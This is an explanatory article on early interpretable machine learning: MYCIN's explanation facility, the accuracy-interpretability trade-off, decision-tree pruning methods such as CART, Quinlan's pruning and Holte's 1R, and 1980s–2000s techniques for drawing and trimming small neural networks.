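# Early interpretability by simplifying and visualising models, and what it cost in predictive accuracy

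## What it meant to understand a model before explainable AI

A machine-learning model is a procedure for turning inputs into a prediction, for instance a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk of death. A computer derives the procedure from past cases instead of a programmer writing it. The model may predict well even though nobody, including its maker, can say how it gets from the inputs to the answer. Alan Turing expected this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

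Work on understanding models is now called "interpretable machine learning" or "explainable AI". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) dates the rapid growth of interest in both to around 2015, based on web searches and publications. People had wanted to understand their models long before that. They mostly used a simpler model or drew a picture of the one they had, and often lost accuracy as a result.

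An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can read and follow. Older papers also call such a model intelligible, comprehensible or transparent. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings they cannot follow.

### Learning from examples

Learning starts from a table of past cases with known answers. A bank might have records of 1,000 finished loans, showing each borrower's income, debts and age, and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions fit the known answers.

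A good fit to old cases is little evidence that a model will work on new ones. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) point out in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that writing one rule per case gives a perfect score, as long as no two cases contradict each other. Such a rule set is useless for the next applicant. It is the extreme form of overfitting, in which a model matches accidents of its training cases that do not recur in new ones. The usual check is to hold some cases back. If the bank builds its model on 700 loans and tests it on another 300, and it is right on 240 of those, the model has a test-set accuracy of 80% and a test-set error of 20%.

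Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If nine in ten patients survive, a model that predicts survival for everybody is 90% accurate but doesn't help a doctor identify the patients at risk. Medical and credit studies therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1, while guessing and predicting survival for everybody both score 0.5.

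Four kinds of model recur. Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were already using it in the early nineteenth century. Logistic regression converts the same kind of sum into a probability between 0 and 1, so a yes/no prediction depends on whether the sum passes a threshold. In both models, the weight on an input shows how much that input raises or lowers the prediction.

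A decision tree makes a prediction through a sequence of questions about the inputs, such as whether income is below some figure and, if so, whether debts are above another. Ambulance crews memorise a hand-made tree called START to sort casualties in seconds. CART (1984), the best-known algorithm for learning a tree from data, finds the question that best separates the yes cases from the no cases, splits the data by the answer, and repeats the search within each part.

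A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Even a tiny network with 20 inputs, ten units in the middle and one output has 221 adjustable numbers.

### The standard that expert systems set

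The most visible AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were "expert systems", which did not learn. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. The usual example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its explanations shaped what users came to expect of a computer's advice.

Under a typical MYCIN rule, number 009, being gram-negative and round is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on the program's certainty scale) that an organism is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a physician could inspect such rules during a consultation. If MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed the current rule in English, with the conditions already established, the one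 still open, and the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY printed the larger goal that the conclusion served. Typing HOW printed the evidence for an earlier step, which was sometimes the physician's own answer to a previous question, such as question 11.

MYCIN generated its explanations from a simple record of the consultation, a tree with a goal at each node and a note of which rules the program had tried there and why any had failed. The WHY command moved up the tree and the HOW command moved down. The program used templates to translate rules into English, which was feasible because the engineers had composed every rule from only 60 basic functions. According to the MYCIN group's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the group later noticed that an English translation would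 partly justify the program's question to a doctor.

Physicians said they cared more about a program explaining its decisions than about it never being wrong. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a medical advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis came second to last, at −0.45, so on average the physicians judged it unimportant. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in computing, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and a questionnaire cannot show what doctors would do with a real program.

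MYCIN's explanations left out much of the medical reasoning behind its rules. Clancey describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* how he discovered this when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The program contained none of that reasoning, so it could show the rule but not the reason for it. It also could not always give a medical reason for asking one question before another, because the order often depended only on the order in which someone had entered the rules.

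A rule trace accurately recorded the steps, but the justification for each step remained with the expert who had supplied it. A learned model has no such expert. A learned tree can at least show its path of questions using the table's column names, but each threshold was chosen because it happened to separate the training cases best. For a neural network, even the trace explains little. The full record of one prediction by the 221-number network above is a list of 210 multiplications and some additions, and the units in the middle don't represent anything we have a name for. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, call such internal parameters "virtually incomprehensible for humans". They also note that even the hand-written rules of expert systems became too complex for their users to understand.

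The two traditions met because getting rules out of specialists by interview was hard. One alternative was to collect the specialists' past decisions and let an algorithm find rules that reproduced them. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, promoted this approach, and in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* he defines an expert system as a source of both "advice and explanation". Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, likewise offer their rule learner as an aid to building expert systems and aim for simple, comprehensible rules. Rule-learning researchers thus adopted the expert-system builders' requirement that a person be able to read the result.

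### Restrict the model, draw it, or explain it afterwards

Someone who wants to understand a learned model has three options. One is to restrict the model from the start to a form that people can read, such as a short tree or a regression with few inputs. Another is to visualise it by plotting the weights of a network, or the curve that relates one input to the prediction. The third is to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour made after training without changing the model. A common way to do that is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates the outputs of the first.

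Simplifying a model and visualising it can overlap. *Towards Comprehensible (Predictive) Modeling* (Gleicher, 2014), a talk by a visualisation researcher, grouped explanations and pictures of existing models together and added another approach, designing the model and its picture together. Drawing a model that already has a drawable shape doesn't reduce its accuracy, but rebuilding a model to make it drawable restricts it and, like any other restriction, may make it less accurate.

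Explaining a model post hoc doesn't change its predictive accuracy, but the explanation may be wrong. A short decision tree is its own explanation, and any accuracy it loses shows up in the test-set error.

### When a simpler form loses accuracy

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the claim that a model must lose predictive accuracy to become easier to understand. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of it in 2001. Two toy problems show when to expect this trade-off.

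Suppose the right answer for two yes/no inputs is "yes" when exactly one of them is yes, and all four combinations are equally common. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, a linear threshold rule answers yes when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. Getting (0, 0) right requires *t* ≥ 0. Getting (1, 0) and (0, 1) right requires *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*. But then the rule wrongly answers yes to (1, 1), so the best such rule gets three of the four combinations right, for an accuracy of 75%. Any weighted sum also ranks the cases no better than chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.5, because each weight's effect when the positive cases are compared with (0, 0) cancels its effect when they are compared with (1, 1).

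A tree with two levels gets all four right: ask about the first input, then about the second. The tree is also perfectly readable. What cost the linear rule a quarter of the cases was that its form could not express the pattern, and the remedy was another readable form. One could even keep the weighted sum and give it a third input, the product of the first two, since *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is the right answer in every case. (A learner might still miss the tree. Either first question leaves yes and no answers evenly mixed in both branches, so an algorithm like CART, which picks each question for its immediate gain, has nothing to go on.)

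In the second problem, noise in the data limits accuracy. If 20% of the answers are flipped at random, in both the training and test cases, a model that has found the true pattern will still disagree with about one test answer in five, so no model's expected accuracy can exceed 80%. This reduces how much accuracy extra complexity can add. On the two-input problem, the tree falls from 100% to 80% and the linear rule from 75% to 65%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. If a simple model already reaches 78%, a more complex one can add at most two points on average.

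Complexity can also reduce accuracy here. A model flexible enough to memorise every training answer is less accurate than the simpler model because it memorises the flipped answers too. For a new case with the same inputs, its stored answer matches the new answer only if neither is flipped (0.8 × 0.8) or both are (0.2 × 0.2), which happens 68% of the time.

A standard exercise for researchers in the 1980s was to read a digit from a seven-segment display in which each segment had a 10% chance of being wrong. David Aha's notes accompanying the data, *LED display domain* (1988), put the best achievable accuracy at 74%. C4, a decision-tree program that trims its trees after growing them, reached 72.6% on 500 test cases. Any other method could improve on that by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error in a test of that size.

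Real data on patients or borrowers mix both situations, and nobody knows the best achievable accuracy in advance. The only way to find out how much a restriction reduces accuracy is to fit the less restricted model as well and compare the two on the same test cases.

### Counting nodes instead of asking readers

Interpretability was harder to measure than accuracy. Accuracy can be checked against a test set with known answers, but, as Molnar and colleagues observe, nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. Researchers mostly measured a model's size instead, by counting the nodes in a tree, the rules and conditions in a rule set, or the variables in a regression. Size was easy to count, and because small models also tend to overfit less, it seemed to indicate both how interpretable a model was and how likely it was to overfit.

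No one knew whether a model's size tracked how well people understood it. In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained, in a passage that Fürnkranz and colleagues quote, that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Studies followed slowly, and their results disagree. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people working with larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. Format mattered as well as size. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) reports that decision tables beat both trees and rule lists in the same study's credit-scoring tasks. In another 2011 study, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models. The students found the larger ones easier to understand when they knew the subject (labour contracts) and harder when they did not (fitting contact lenses).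 Earlier, in a 1993 study, medical experts had rejected a tree's rules as too short.

Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own test, showing people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. Across 1,002 judgments, people found the longer rules more plausible in two of four subject areas, and length made no clear difference in the other two. However, people can find a rule plausible without understanding it. In one of the two areas where they favoured longer rules, the preference vanished once participants had to show that they knew what "and" means in a rule.

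Small size helps more often when the test is whether people can use a model, but not reliably. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) gave people who could program either a tree with 31 nodes or a much shorter rule list, both describing the same diabetes model, and asked them questions about it. Those given the tree did at least as well as those given the rule list.

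Tests with people stayed rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) that had tested their explanations on people. The search relied on words in titles and abstracts and must have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Researchers also still measure interpretability by counting a model's parts. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, and compare only models of the same family because there is no set way to convert nodes into coefficients. People usually call trees readable and neural networks black boxes, whatever their size. Bibal (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, doubted this rule because a very simple support vector machine, a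 type of classifier usually considered a black box, may be easier to read than a very complex tree.

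## Pruned decision trees and one-rule classifiers

A decision tree is easy to read only while it is small, and tree-learning algorithms tend to grow large ones. Each extra question sorts the training cases a little better, so the algorithm keeps adding questions until each leaf (an end point, where the tree gives its answer) holds cases of one kind or no useful question remains. In the 1980s several researchers developed ways to prune, or cut back, such trees so that people could read them, and found that pruning often improved accuracy too, up to a point.

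### How CART chooses its questions

CART is named after *Classification and Regression Trees*, a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. Each question in a CART tree has two possible answers. To compare questions, the program uses the Gini index to measure how mixed the resulting groups are. The index for a group is 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class *k*. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for a group with two classes in equal numbers.

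Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, use a toy table of 14 Saturday mornings. Nine mornings suit some unspecified activity and five do not, so the Gini index starts at 1 − (9/14)² − (5/14)² = 0.459. Splitting on humidity gives two groups of seven, one with three suitable mornings and one with six. Their indices are 0.490 and 0.245, which average 0.367. Splitting on whether the sky is overcast separates four mornings, all suitable, from ten others, five suitable and five not, and the average weighted by group size is 0.357. No other single question gives a lower average, so CART would split on overcast skies first.

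CART would have chosen humidity first if it had simply counted errors. When each group is given its majority answer, the humidity question reduces the errors from five to four, while the overcast question leaves them at five. The overcast question scores better on the Gini index because it separates out four mornings that need no further questions. CART then searches again within the ten mixed mornings, where humidity is the best question and reduces the errors to two. This search is called greedy because it takes the best question at each step and never goes back to change one.

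### A price for each leaf

CART lets the tree grow too large and prunes it afterwards. Stopping early is risky because a question that achieves nothing by itself may make a very good one possible further down. An earlier technical report by Breiman and Stone, reposted in 2016 as *Machine Learning Classic*, already contains the main idea, which is to penalise a tree both for its errors and for its number of leaves. The score to minimise is

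error rate + *α* × number of leaves,

where *α* is the price of a leaf. Suppose a branch with 10 leaves makes 20 errors in 1,000 training cases, and collapsing it into one leaf would make 29. The branch costs 0.020 + 10*α* and the single leaf costs 0.029 + *α*. The two are equal when 9*α* = 0.009, so CART cuts the branch once *α* exceeds 0.001.

As *α* rises from zero, the branches that contribute least per leaf are removed first, producing a series of ever smaller trees that ends with a single leaf. Choosing among them by training error would nearly always favour the largest, so Breiman and Stone set *α* using data not used to grow the tree, through either a single held-out portion or cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. To favour simplicity, the CART book also suggests choosing the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error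 of the lowest.

### Quinlan's pruning methods

J. Ross Quinlan, who developed C4, put readability first in *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1987). Experts often could not understand the large trees meant to help them, and Quinlan doubted that something so opaque should be called knowledge, however well it worked. The paper compared four ways to simplify trees: CART's pruning, two pruning methods of Quinlan's own, and converting the tree into if-then rules that could be shortened separately.

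Reduced-error pruning, the simpler of Quinlan's two methods, needs a held-back set of cases. The program works upwards from the bottom of the tree and replaces a branch with a single leaf whenever the leaf makes no more errors on the held-back cases than the branch does. Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro (1997), in *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees*, prove that this finds the smallest of the pruned trees that are most accurate on those cases. But because the pruning ignores the training cases, it can remove a branch that many of them supported if few held-back cases reach it.

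Pessimistic pruning grows the tree on all the data, then corrects for the tendency of training errors to understate the true error. It adds half an error for every leaf and keeps a branch only if the branch's corrected total, plus one standard error, is lower than the corrected total for a single leaf. If all 1,000 cases pass through the same 10-leaf branch, its 20 errors become 25, with a standard error of √(25 × 975 / 1,000), or about 4.9, for a total of 29.9. The single leaf's 29 errors become 29.5, which is lower, so the program cuts the branch. If the leaf had made 30 errors, the program would have kept the branch.

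Esposito and colleagues object that the half error has no statistical justification. The correction comes from a method for approximating one probability distribution by another, and in pruning it only adds a fixed penalty for each leaf, which suits some problems and not others. C4.5, the successor to C4 and for years the standard program to compare against, instead estimates each branch's error from the binomial distribution, at a confidence level that the user can change.

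Quinlan and Rivest later ran C4 with pessimistic pruning on six of the 1987 data sets, growing each tree on two-thirds of the cases and testing it on the rest. They compared it with their own pruning rule, which counts the bits needed to describe a tree and list the cases it gets wrong. For the Saturday table, a five-leaf tree classifies all 14 mornings correctly, but describing it takes 23.8 bits, while listing the 14 answers takes only 14 bits. The rule therefore rejects the tree and predicts "suitable" for every morning. Giving errors more weight relative to tree size makes the rule accept larger trees.

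| Data set | C4, pessimistic pruning | Bit-counting rule, strict | Bit-counting rule, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroid | 11.0 leaves, 0.55% error | 11 leaves, 0.6% | 19 leaves, 0.5% |
| Discordant thyroid tests | 13.6 leaves, 1.25% | 15 leaves, 1.9% | 31 leaves, 1.1% |
| Faulty digit display | 56.0 leaves, 28.1% | 83 leaves, 26.9% | 95 leaves, 27.0% |
| Credit | 32.5 leaves, 16.1% | 14 leaves, 17.4% | 76 leaves, 17.0% |
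| Chess endgame | 62.6 leaves, 13.6% | 15 leaves, 17.9% | 71 leaves, 12.0% |
| Artificial (Prob-Disj) | 42.6 leaves, 14.9% | 17 leaves, 20.5% | 69 leaves, 13.0% |

The thyroid trees are short enough to read and almost always right. On the chess and artificial problems, the strict rule also gave readable trees, but it added 5.9 and 7.5 percentage points of error over the lenient one. Quinlan and Rivest judged those trees "probably too small". On the credit data, an intermediate setting had an error of 13.5%, lower than both the small tree and the large one. The bit-counting figures each come from a single tree, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

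### When pruning raises accuracy and when it lowers it

The first cuts made in pruning a decision tree mostly remove splits that fit chance patterns in the training data, so accuracy on new cases can rise. Once those splits are gone, further pruning removes splits that capture real patterns, and accuracy falls. How soon accuracy starts to fall depends on the data.

Cestnik and Bratko's 1991 results show both effects. Their method treats every leaf as though it contained *m* extra cases with the same mix of classes as the whole data set. A larger *m* generally means heavier pruning. On hepatitis records, accuracy rose from 79.8% with *m* at 0 to 85.5% with *m* at 12, then fell to 83.8% for *m* of 32 and above. On lymphography records, pruning could improve accuracy very little. Accuracy was 77.5% with *m* at 0, 75.0% at 16, 69.1% at 128 and 56.1% at 999, which is about the same as always guessing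 the most common diagnosis.

In one set of tests on breast cancer records from Ljubljana, C4 without pruning predicted the outcome correctly 66.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% for always guessing the majority class. Pruning raised C4's accuracy to 71.5%. Mingers (1989), in *An Empirical Comparison of Pruning Methods for Decision Tree Induction*, found that CART's method and reduced-error pruning both performed well across several domains. CART's method produced the most accurate trees, which had only two or three leaves in four of the five domains. In their own experiments, however, Esposito and colleagues found that holding back cases for pruning was generally not worth the loss of training data.

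Some users might accept lower accuracy in exchange for a smaller tree. In *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, Bohanec and Bratko (1994) started with fully accurate trees and searched for the most accurate pruned tree of each size. For the same loss of accuracy, they could generally simplify trees from real data much further than trees from artificial problems.

### Holte's one-question rules

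In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Robert Holte (1993) asked how well a model could predict from one input, using a program called 1R. For each input, 1R builds a rule that predicts the most common class among the training cases with each value. It then keeps the rule that makes the fewest training errors. On the 14 Saturdays, an outlook rule (no if sunny, yes if overcast or rainy) and a humidity rule each make four errors, so 1R would pick between them at random.

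1R divides numeric attributes into intervals, and it could overfit by giving every patient's age a separate one. Holte therefore required each interval except the last to contain more than six cases of its most common class, or more than three in the two smallest data sets. 1R treats "missing" as a separate value.

Holte compared 1R with an early version of C4.5 on 16 data sets that researchers used routinely, ranging in size from 47 diseased soybean plants to 8,124 mushrooms. For each, he trained both programs on a random two-thirds of the cases, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. One task was to classify members of Congress as Democrats or Republicans from their votes on 16 issues. A rule that used only the vote on freezing physicians' fees was right 95.2% of the time, against 95.6% for C4.5. Another published program had reached 88.2% with a 12-leaf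 tree.

On average, 1R's one-question rules were 5.7 points less accurate than the trees. Much of that gap came from two data sets. On a chess endgame, 1R scored 67.6% and the trees 99.2%, and on the soybeans, 1R scored 81.0% and the trees 97.5%. On the other 14 data sets, the average gap was 3.1 points. Always guessing the most common class would have been right about 62% of the time on those 14, compared with 81% for 1R and 84% for the trees, so most of what the trees had learned was available from a single column.

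The chess and soybean failures came partly from the form of the rule. A rule that tests only one input can predict no more classes than that input has values. An older version of the soybean data had 15 diseases, and no input had more than 10 values. Even if those values had matched the 10 most common diseases perfectly, the rule would have reached only 86% accuracy, 11 points below published results from more complex rules.

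A small average gap can also mislead. On the mushroom data, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, 1R was wrong 1.6% of the time and the tree was never wrong. On the hypothyroid data, the gap was only 1.9 points, but 1R made about three times as many errors as the tree (2.8% against 0.9%). On the breast cancer and hepatitis data, both programs were within about three points of the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so their scores were similar mostly because neither had learned much.

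Holte's measurements also suggest that the size of a tree is an incomplete measure of its readability. The deepest path in a C4.5 tree had 6.6 questions on average, but classifying a typical case took only 2.3. A doctor following one patient through the tree would usually have had little more to read than with 1R, although understanding the whole model would have required reading much more.

### Were the data sets too easy?

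Few people would expect a single question to be enough to solve a real problem, and Holte himself raised the objection that the standard data sets might be unusually easy. He agreed that some real problems are hard, such as predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and that his data sets did not represent them. But he denied that researchers had made the standard data sets easy by choosing convenient cases and columns.

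To support this, Holte checked the published history of each dataset. Nine were known or very likely to be ordinary records with little alteration. He could find no account of how five others were made. Only two, the chess and soybean datasets, looked engineered to suit a learning program, and 1R did worst on them. A chess expert had designed the chess columns with the help of a tree-learning program built for the purpose.

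This is a good answer to the charge of doctored data, but it is weaker evidence about practical problems in general, because nobody chose the 16 data sets to represent them. People also choose which columns to record based on what they expect to matter. A thyroid file contains thyroid tests because doctors already knew which tests to order, and that knowledge did much to simplify the problem before anyone ran a program on the data. Holte appropriately concluded only that problems like these come up often, and that anyone who proposes a complex model for one should show that it beats a simple rule by enough to justify the complexity.

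### What greedy search can miss

A program may produce a poor small tree even when a good one exists. Esposito and colleagues give an eight-point numerical version of the exclusive-or problem, in which the class depends on whether the two inputs have the same sign. A tree of three questions classifies every point correctly, but again no first question brings any immediate gain.

Growing the tree anyway and pruning it later, as CART does, helps only if the first question happens to be good, because pruning can remove branches but cannot replace that question with a better one. When all the possible first questions are tied, the program may start with a cut that separates two points from the other six and go on to grow a large tree whose leaves capture no real pattern. Pruning would then rightly reduce the tree to a single leaf. Small changes in the data can also change the first question.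 Without the third Saturday in the table, humidity beats overcast skies by 0.337 to 0.385. Breiman later made use of this instability in random forests.

In *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier* (1995), Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten considered this blindness to combinations widespread among practical learning programs, and extended 1R to reduce it. Quinlan and Rivest suggested looking two levels ahead before choosing each question. Looking further ahead soon takes too much computation. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are 7,220 ways to choose the questions for a full tree of two levels, about 758 million for three levels and about 5 × 10¹⁸ for four. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of the problem, finding the tree that needs the fewest questions on average, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem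 grows.

It was hard to tell how often greedy search missed a better small tree in practice. Holte's survey of published results includes a rare comparison, made by Weiss and Kapouleas in 1989, between CART and PVM, a program that searched thoroughly through short rules. Both were 77.1% accurate on the breast cancer data. CART scored 99.4% to PVM's 99.3% on the hypothyroid data, and 95.3% to PVM's 96.0% on the iris data. Greedy search lost almost nothing on these three problems, but PVM's search was not exhaustive either. Only later programs, which could prove a small tree optimal, allowed a firmer answer.

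## Drawing and trimming small neural networks

Unlike a short decision tree, which people can read as a diagram, a neural network is a long list of numbers. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tried to make networks readable by drawing their weights or trimming the parts that contributed little. Drawing a network doesn't change its predictions, but limiting its size or number of inputs to keep the drawing readable can reduce accuracy.

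### Weights as black and white squares

A Hinton diagram, named after the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, shows each weight as a square whose area represents the weight's size. White squares represent positive weights, which push the receiving unit towards switching on, and black squares represent negative ones.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which popularised backpropagation, used a drawing of this kind. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how changing each weight would change the error. One of the paper's networks learned two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated anyone's nationality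 or generation.

The network encoded each of the 24 people using only six units, and a drawing of the 144 weights into these units showed what several of them represented. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the others ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the same position in the other tree, which explains how the network could apply what it learned from one tree to the other. The researchers left four of the 104 facts out of training, and the network completed all four correctly, but four cases are too few to estimate its accuracy.

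To make the drawing easier to read, Rumelhart and colleagues used weight decay, shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update. Weights that did little to reduce the error shrank towards zero, so the size of a remaining square indicated how useful the weight was. Unlike the drawing, weight decay changed the network itself. The paper gives no result without it, so its effect on this network's accuracy is unknown.

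### The mirror-symmetry network

In another example from the same paper, the entire solution is visible in the weights. The network receives a row of six 0s and 1s and must determine whether the row reads the same in both directions, as 101101 does. Eight of the 64 possible rows are symmetric. No single input is evidence either way, so the network cannot solve the task by adding up evidence from each input separately. It therefore has two hidden units between the inputs and the output, and 17 adjustable numbers in all. After 1,425 passes through the 64 rows, the weights into the hidden units were as follows.

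| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Second hidden unit | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

For each hidden unit, the weights at mirrored positions are equal and opposite, so a symmetric row adds up to zero. For 101101, the first unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. Each hidden unit also adds a negative constant, called a bias, to its total, so it stays off when that total is zero. The output unit has a positive bias of 6.4, so it stays on, indicating that the row is symmetric, unless a hidden unit turns it off.

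The weights also come in three sizes so that no asymmetric row gives a total of zero. If they were all the same size, 100100 would add up to zero, because positions 1 and 4 have opposite signs. With the actual weights it gives 14.2 − 7.2 = 7.0. The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are almost exactly in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a binary number. The eight possible left halves give the first hidden unit different totals: −3.6, 0, 3.6, 7.2, 10.6, 14.2, 17.8 and 21.4. Only the mirror-image right half can therefore cancel a left half. Any asymmetric row gives one hidden unit a total of at least 3.4 and the other a negative total of about the same size. The unit with the positive total switches on, and its weight of −8.8 outweighs the output unit's bias of 6.4, so the answer is no.

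Bau cites this network as an early case of researchers working out a learned algorithm after training. The network surprised the people who trained it. *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), a longer account by the same three researchers, describes another run that ended with different weights in the same 1:2:4 ratio, and calls the solution much more elegant than any they had considered. It also warns that hidden units are usually hard to interpret, especially when a network has more of them than it needs. Information then tends to spread across the pattern of activity, and individual units mean little on their own.

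### Cluster analysis in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, faced this problem with NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. NETtalk reads seven letters at a time and predicts the sound of the middle one. Its 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units, and it has 18,629 weights. A Hinton diagram of one hidden unit's connections would need 229 squares, and covering all the hidden units would take 80 such diagrams.

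Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the activity of the hidden units instead of the weights. They used a network that was 95% correct on the 1,000 common words it was trained on. About a fifth of its hidden units were highly active for any given letter. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several patterns. They then averaged each unit's activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairs, such as the letter *c* pronounced as *k*. This gave every pair a list of 80 numbers, one per hidden unit. A clustering program grouped the most similar lists, then merged similar groups until they formed a single tree.

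The tree completely separated vowels from consonants. It grouped vowel pairs mainly by letter and consonant pairs more by similarity of sound. When the researchers repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights, the final weights were completely different, but the groupings differed only in some details. They could not find individual units that did the same job in different networks. A clear drawing of one network's weights would therefore have shown only one of many equally good solutions. A follow-up, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987), added factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many measurements.

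A cluster tree shows which inputs a network treats alike, but not how it arrives at a sound, and nobody could use it to predict how NETtalk would pronounce a new word. The split between vowels and consonants is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had coded the output sounds by features such as vowel height, so the network had to produce quite different outputs for vowels and consonants.

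### Later drawing tools

Hinton diagrams don't show how the units connect to each other. *Preliminary Research*, from a software project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, adds that people judge areas less reliably than lengths. Wejchert and Tesauro's *Neural Network Visualization* addressed both problems with the bond diagram, which draws each unit as a disc and each weight as a triangle pointing from one unit towards another. The triangle's length shows the size of the weight.

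Wejchert and Tesauro of IBM also plotted how each hidden unit's weights moved during training. In failed runs, one of the two hidden units usually had weights with the wrong signs early on, and training could not correct them. The final error alone would not have revealed this. On their ordinary workstation, the animation was too slow to use live with more than about 30 weights, and they left networks with thousands of units to future work.

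In *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1992) surveyed tools for visualising neural networks and wrote that networks are hard to understand because they have so many numerical parameters. They found networks easier to interpret when the connections and starting weights were built from a set of roughly correct rules, though this approach requires someone to have those rules already.

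Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, drew networks together with the data passing through them. A large weight into a hidden unit may matter little if the weight out of that unit is small, so their program multiplies the two and draws a thicker line for a larger product. They tried it on a network that finds boundaries between materials in an MRI scan of a head. In the drawing, four hidden units appeared to contribute little. Removing them reduced computation by 15% and changed the result by about 0.5%.

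Tzeng and Ma then drew a spam filter with 82 inputs and 100 hidden units, which has 8,200 connections between those two layers. They acknowledged that the drawing became cluttered, and made a second one that showed only the inputs, with the words "free" and "need" standing out as large discs. The second drawing is readable because it leaves out every connection, so it shows which words matter but not how they combine.

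Even the size of a disc can mislead, because the importance score behind it ignores whether each product is positive or negative. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, they cancel each other out and don't affect the prediction, but both still add to the scores of their inputs.

### Removing whole units

Trimming changes the network itself, so it can change the predictions. In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky compared looking inside a network to looking inside a brain, where "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They proposed removing the least useful units until the remaining skeleton was simple enough to describe with a few rules.

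They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a separate pass through the training cases for every unit, so they estimated it instead. They gave each unit a notional coefficient *α*, set to 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal. The rate at which the error rises as *α* starts to fall from 1, −∂*E*/∂*α* at *α* = 1, estimates the unit's relevance. A procedure much like backpropagation computes this rate for all units together. The program removes the unit with the lowest estimate, retrains the network, and repeats until the network reaches a size the user chose in advance.

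One of their tests showed that weights can be misleading. A network had four inputs, and the first always matched the right answer, so the network needed no others. The second and third were partly correlated with the answer, and the fourth was uncorrelated. Averaged over 100 runs, the weights on the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. A Hinton diagram of these weights would have suggested that the second and third inputs mattered. But the measured relevance was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the others, and the shortcut also clearly identified the first input as the important one.

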